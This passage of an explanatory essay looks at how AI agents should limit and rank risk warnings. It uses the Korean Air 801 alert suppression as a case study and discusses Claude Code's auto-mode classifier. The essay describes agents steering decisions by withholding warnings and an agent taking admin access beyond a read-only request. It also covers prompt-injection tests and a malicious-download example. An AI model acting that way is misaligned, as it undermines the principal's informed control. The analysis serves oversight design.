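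If the developer does want to reward something, accuracy is a safer choice. The agent can attach a probability to each warning, and the developer can check whether harms rated at 20% happen in about a fifth of the cases where nobody intervened. This check works for broken links and outages, but it is of little use for a harm rated at 1 in 2,000, for the same reason that 20 quiet outcomes are. A person still has to read those warnings and compare them with what the agent knew when it wrote them.

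## What if the withheld warning was the one that mattered?

Any limit on warnings will sometimes remove one that would have prevented harm. In a well-documented case from air traffic control, an agency silenced most of a warning system because too many of its alarms were false, and an airliner then crashed in the area the system no longer covered.

### Korean Air Flight 801

At about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, a Boeing 747 from Seoul hit Nimitz Hill, roughly three miles from the airport on Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. Rain hid the airport from the crew. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, each with a minimum altitude. The captain went below two of those minimums too early.

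Controllers had a system for catching this mistake. It compares an aircraft's altitude with a terrain map and alerts a controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be, so that someone can warn the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed it at Guam in 1990 with a radius of 55 nautical miles. According to *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's summary of the accident, the system produced many nuisance alerts. From February 1995, new software blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar, leaving only a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area.

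The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), describes a simulation in which the unrestricted system gave an alert 64 seconds before impact. The board concluded that this would probably have warned the approach controller, and that 64 seconds was long enough for him to tell the tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

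NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system, and the agency's failure to manage the system adequately, as contributing to the accident. It gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's training contributed to those failures.

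Other warnings did reach people that night but didn't help. Twelve seconds before impact, an automatic voice in the cockpit called "minimums". The NTSB calculated that if the captain had started climbing then, the plane would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. When the same equipment warned that the plane was descending too fast, the first officer replied that the rate was okay. A low-altitude alert also appeared on another of the approach controller's screens about six seconds before the crash, but he wasn't monitoring the flight.

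The FAA had meant the restriction to be temporary, but it couldn't give investigators its specific reasons for it. An internal review in July 1995 labeled the restriction "informational", so nobody had to correct it. Replacement software in 1996 kept it, and a second review in April 1997 didn't mention it. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored full coverage with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. So by August 1997, at least, there was a workable option between allowing every alarm and suppressing almost all of them.

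The FAA blocked alerts by location, however serious the danger, whereas a warning budget is supposed to keep the warnings about severe harm. That requires the agent to tell beforehand which warnings are important. If the Guam software could have done so reliably, the FAA would not have needed to block alerts by location.

### The case against withholding

Someone who rejects warning budgets altogether could argue as follows:

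1. An agent's estimates are worst for rare, severe harms, where a missing warning costs the most.
2. The principal suffers the loss but didn't choose which warning to leave out.
3. By selecting the warnings, the agent influences what the principal decides.
4. The agent should therefore report every risk it finds and let the principal judge them.

The three premises are largely true. The conclusion also needs the principal to read what the agent reports, and an unread warning protects nobody.

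### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the broken client links in the shared drive example would cost the firm $10,000, rather than the $1,000 the agent estimated, because one of them is in a bid that a client will open the next morning. If the other figures stay the same, that warning is worth $2,400 and should rank first, ahead of the contract history at $1,800 and the personnel folder at $1,080. But the agent valued it at $240, so the cap of two warnings excluded it.

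The table compares four messages using the true value of the links. As before, the firm heeds a single warning 80% of the time, and each further warning multiplies that rate by 0.9, or by 0.7 in the last column.

| Warnings in the message | Net value at 0.9 | Net value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract history, personnel folder (what the agent sent) | $2,054 | $1,593 |
| All five | $2,745 | $973 |
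| Client links, contract history | $3,004 | $2,332 |
| Client links, contract history, personnel folder | $3,391 | $2,040 |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the critic is right, and the firm would have done better with all five warnings than with the two it got. With 0.7, the two warnings do better even though the agent left out the most valuable one. At that multiplier, the firm would heed each of five warnings only 19% of the time, so it would probably miss the links anyway and would be much more likely to miss the contract history too.

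Reporting everything doesn't improve the estimate either, because it passes the job to a manager who has less time for it. But the manager may know about the bid, which the agent doesn't, and that is an advantage of the longer list.

The agent can get some of that advantage by setting the loss in the formula to the average of the losses it thinks possible, weighted by their probability. If it sees a 1 in 20 chance that the links are worth $10,000, the average loss is $1,450 instead of $1,000, and the warning is worth $348. With a multiplier of 0.9, a third warning has to be worth about $335, so the warning about the links would narrowly qualify. The agent could also check in seconds how many clients opened the links last month.

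This works less well for the harms that worry the critic most. The agent can't account for a possibility it hasn't thought of, and it has almost no experience to help it judge the odds of very rare harms. A warning budget therefore needs some safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's estimates.

### Omissions the principal didn't choose

It isn't clear that pilots at Guam could have known about the restriction. The 1995 review said that the FAA had issued a notice about it, but neither investigators nor the FAA could find one, and the FAA said it wouldn't normally issue one in such a case. An agent that drops warnings without saying so would likewise leave its principal relying on warnings that won't come.

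A long list of warnings doesn't give the principal much more choice. A manager who stops reading after the second of five warnings misses the other three without knowing what they were. An agent that withholds warnings at least chooses which ones to give by their estimated value, while the manager misses warnings because of their order in the list and how busy the day is.

That is a good reason for the agent to choose which warnings to show, but not for hiding that it does so. The firm can't approve each omission without reading the warning to be omitted. But it can approve the rule for omitting warnings if it knows the cap on their number, which kinds of risk the cap tends to remove, and where to find the omitted warnings.

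### Selecting warnings can steer the decision

The agent's choice of warnings may change what the firm does. A manager who reads about the contract history and the personnel folder will probably ask for a backup and a change of settings and let the migration run that evening, while a manager who reads about the client links may postpone it until after the bid. If a developer has trained the agent to finish jobs, the agent may also have learned to favour warnings that let the job go ahead.

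Reporting everything doesn't make an agent neutral, because the order and wording of a full list also steer the user. A more practical remedy is to have something other than the agent trying to complete the task rank the warnings. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier judges the agent's actions. The software first removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command. When Anthropic tried leaving them in, the classifier did worse on the company's test of actions that overstepped the user's instructions.

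A second model could rank the firm's flags in a similar way, without reading the agent's case for going ahead. It would still need facts the agent has looked up, such as the new provider's policy on old versions. Anthropic's classifier has a related weakness. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

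### The always-warn class

An always-warn class is a set of risks that the agent must raise even if it has used up its warning budget. The firm might include permanent loss of the only copy of a record and exposure of personal data. The agent then only has to recognise the kind of harm, so a bad estimate of its probability can't remove the warning.

The class wouldn't have covered the warning about the client links, since broken links are neither of those things. After losing the bid, the firm would be tempted to add "anything a client might notice". It would be tempted to add another category after each later accident, because in hindsight the missing line always looks like little trouble to add, as Williams pointed out in *Cotton*. Removing a category is harder, since whoever does it may be blamed for the next loss.

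Suppose the agent does 20 jobs a day and each exempt category applies to one job in 20. Two categories would produce two warnings a day, but ten would produce ten, which is all the manager in the earlier example could handle. The exempt warnings would then use up the entire budget, and the agent would again be sending warnings without ranking them.

Anthropic reports that the classifier in its software comes with more than twenty default rules about what to block, ranging from deleting cloud storage to disabling logs. This list can be broad because a wrongful block usually just makes the agent retry once. The company also has a much smaller category of "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should never approve. An always-warn class should be more like the shorter list, because every warning takes a person's attention.

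The firm can keep the class small by defining each category tightly and giving it an expiry date. It can also test the wording on last month's flags. If "anything a client might notice" would have produced 60 warnings, the firm might try "links that clients have opened in the past week" instead.

### Recording and auditing suppressed flags

The linked list of flags suggested earlier can also record the agent's estimates and its reason for withholding each flag. Few managers will open the list on an ordinary day, so it is weak protection against any particular harm. It is more useful to someone who suspects a problem, such as a salesperson who hears about the migration and wants to check on the bid.

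Staff on the first FAA review found the restriction two years before the crash and wrote it down, but nothing happened, so a list of suppressed flags needs a named person who has to act on it. Standing rules such as "don't warn about links" also need an expiry date.

An auditor who checks suppressed warnings at random will probably miss the ones that mattered. An agent that suppresses four warnings per job and does 20 jobs a day will suppress 1,600 in a month of 20 working days. If one in every 1,000 should have gone to the manager, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them. The auditor would do better to sort the list by how bad each harm would be and ignore the agent's estimate of how likely it was, because for rare harms that estimate is the least trustworthy number on the list.

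Who should do the audit depends on the kind of error. Someone on the firm's sales team could have said at once that the links were worth $10,000, especially if asked before seeing the agent's figure, but an outsider wouldn't know that. However, an outside auditor who sees many firms' lists could notice that the agent tends to drop a certain kind of risk, perhaps the kind that makes customers cancel a job. The company that sells the agent has less reason to look for that pattern.

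The list also creates risks. It describes a firm's weak points, including a personnel folder that may be open to all staff, so the firm has to restrict who can read it. It also records dangers that the agent knew about and didn't mention, which could hurt the developer in a lawsuit. A developer may therefore prefer not to keep such a list, so a firm that wants one should probably ask for it in the contract.

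### A budget set by the principal

If the firm sets the budget, it has chosen the rule, though not each omission. Users of coding agents already make similar choices about approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how engineers at three of Anthropic's customers adjust Claude Code:

- At the robotics company Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it.
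- A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.
- An engineer at Gusto uses auto mode for most of his work but checks every action himself when it touches live systems.

Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical. Still, the choices are sensible, and all depend on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. The firm could likewise set a low cap for tidying folders and a high one for anything that involves clients.

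Writing down a preference doesn't guarantee that software will enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that users write in Claude Code's instruction file with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and a check by human annotators suggests the real share is well below that. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission settings don't inspect. If the firm writes "always tell us before you delete anything for good", it may be relying entirely on the agent to follow it.

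It also matters who can change the settings. Programmers often download other people's projects, which can include settings files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), such a file can't switch on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks. A warning budget needs the same protection, or a stranger's file could turn off the firm's warnings.

### Auto mode as a substitute for prompts

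In Claude Code's auto mode, software takes over most approval decisions from the user. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. Auto mode handles an action in four steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read, edits inside the project, and anything the user has specifically permitted.
2. Other actions go to the two-stage classifier, which receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take.
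3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and either finds a safer way or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

A separate check scans the web pages and files the agent reads for planted instructions, and warns the agent to be suspicious if it finds any.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six. Having people like them review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate to just under 90%. On this evidence, removing the prompts reduces users' safety very little.

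A careful engineer checking a live system would probably catch more than the testers did, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to such systems. The classifier's 11% miss rate was also measured on planted commands that were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic reported for real cases, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits.

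The flagged sessions from real use also favour auto mode, though less clearly. Serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), and the gap held at every level of severity. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 63 serious harms. If the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and about 2,600 of the auto mode sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Other differences could hide a safety benefit of auto mode. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, according to Vorwerck, and more can go wrong in a longer session.

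Results for one automatic reviewer may not apply to another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested eight of them on 160 requests, 80 of which they should have refused. Two made no mistakes. The other six failed in different ways, and one that relied on content-safety labels allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. A firm that replaces its prompts with automatic review should test its own reviewer.

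Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's figures in a blog post on 8 August 2026. He accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

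Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models with no permission checks, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models, and the result is weak evidence of what auto mode adds.

Willison gives an example that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes an instruction to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks like an ordinary part of the job, but it is a malicious program that sends out the user's data. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm in the wrong hands. That protection works even when nobody recognises the danger, but the firm's agent can't move files that it isn't allowed to open. The firm could still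 deny it permission to delete anything permanently.

Auto mode replaces approval requests better than it replaces warnings, because a classifier can correctly approve a migration the firm requested without telling the firm what it will lose.

### Making the warning unnecessary

Each of these safeguards still depends on somebody noticing the right risk in time. An agent can sometimes avoid that dependence by choosing an action the firm can reverse. For the shared drive, it could copy the files to the new provider and keep the old drive available as read-only for three months. The contract history and original file dates would survive there, and the clients' links would still open, even if the agent didn't know that one of those links was worth $10,000.

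Suppose three more months of storage cost $300. The agent originally estimated the expected lasting loss from the contract history, links and file dates at $2,320 in total, so keeping the old drive would pay for itself if it prevented about an eighth of that loss. It would also protect against some harms the agent never thought of. The firm would still need one warning before the drive closes, since it may want an old contract draft years later. Files the firm wanted deleted for privacy reasons shouldn't stay on the old drive.

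Sometimes an agent can take a safer route and still do everything the user asked. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says that auto mode caught the mismatch. A warning about the administrative role would have been accurate, but choosing a role that could only read billing data would have made the warning unnecessary.

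If there is no reversible way to do the job, the agent can delay part of it. When it can't tell who will be able to open the personnel folder, it can move everything else that evening and leave the folder until someone answers in the morning. But if the contract with the old provider ends at midnight, the firm could lose the whole drive by waiting, and the agent should say so while there is still time to extend the contract.

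Pilots have a standard procedure for this kind of doubt, called a missed approach. They stop descending, climb away and try again, and they don't need to work out what has gone wrong first. The NTSB concluded that the cockpit callouts should have led the captain of Flight 801 to do this. If nobody answers the warning from the firm's agent about the contract history, and the agent can't save the old versions itself, it should likewise stop before the step that destroys them, because the firm can run the migration another day but can't get the old drafts back.
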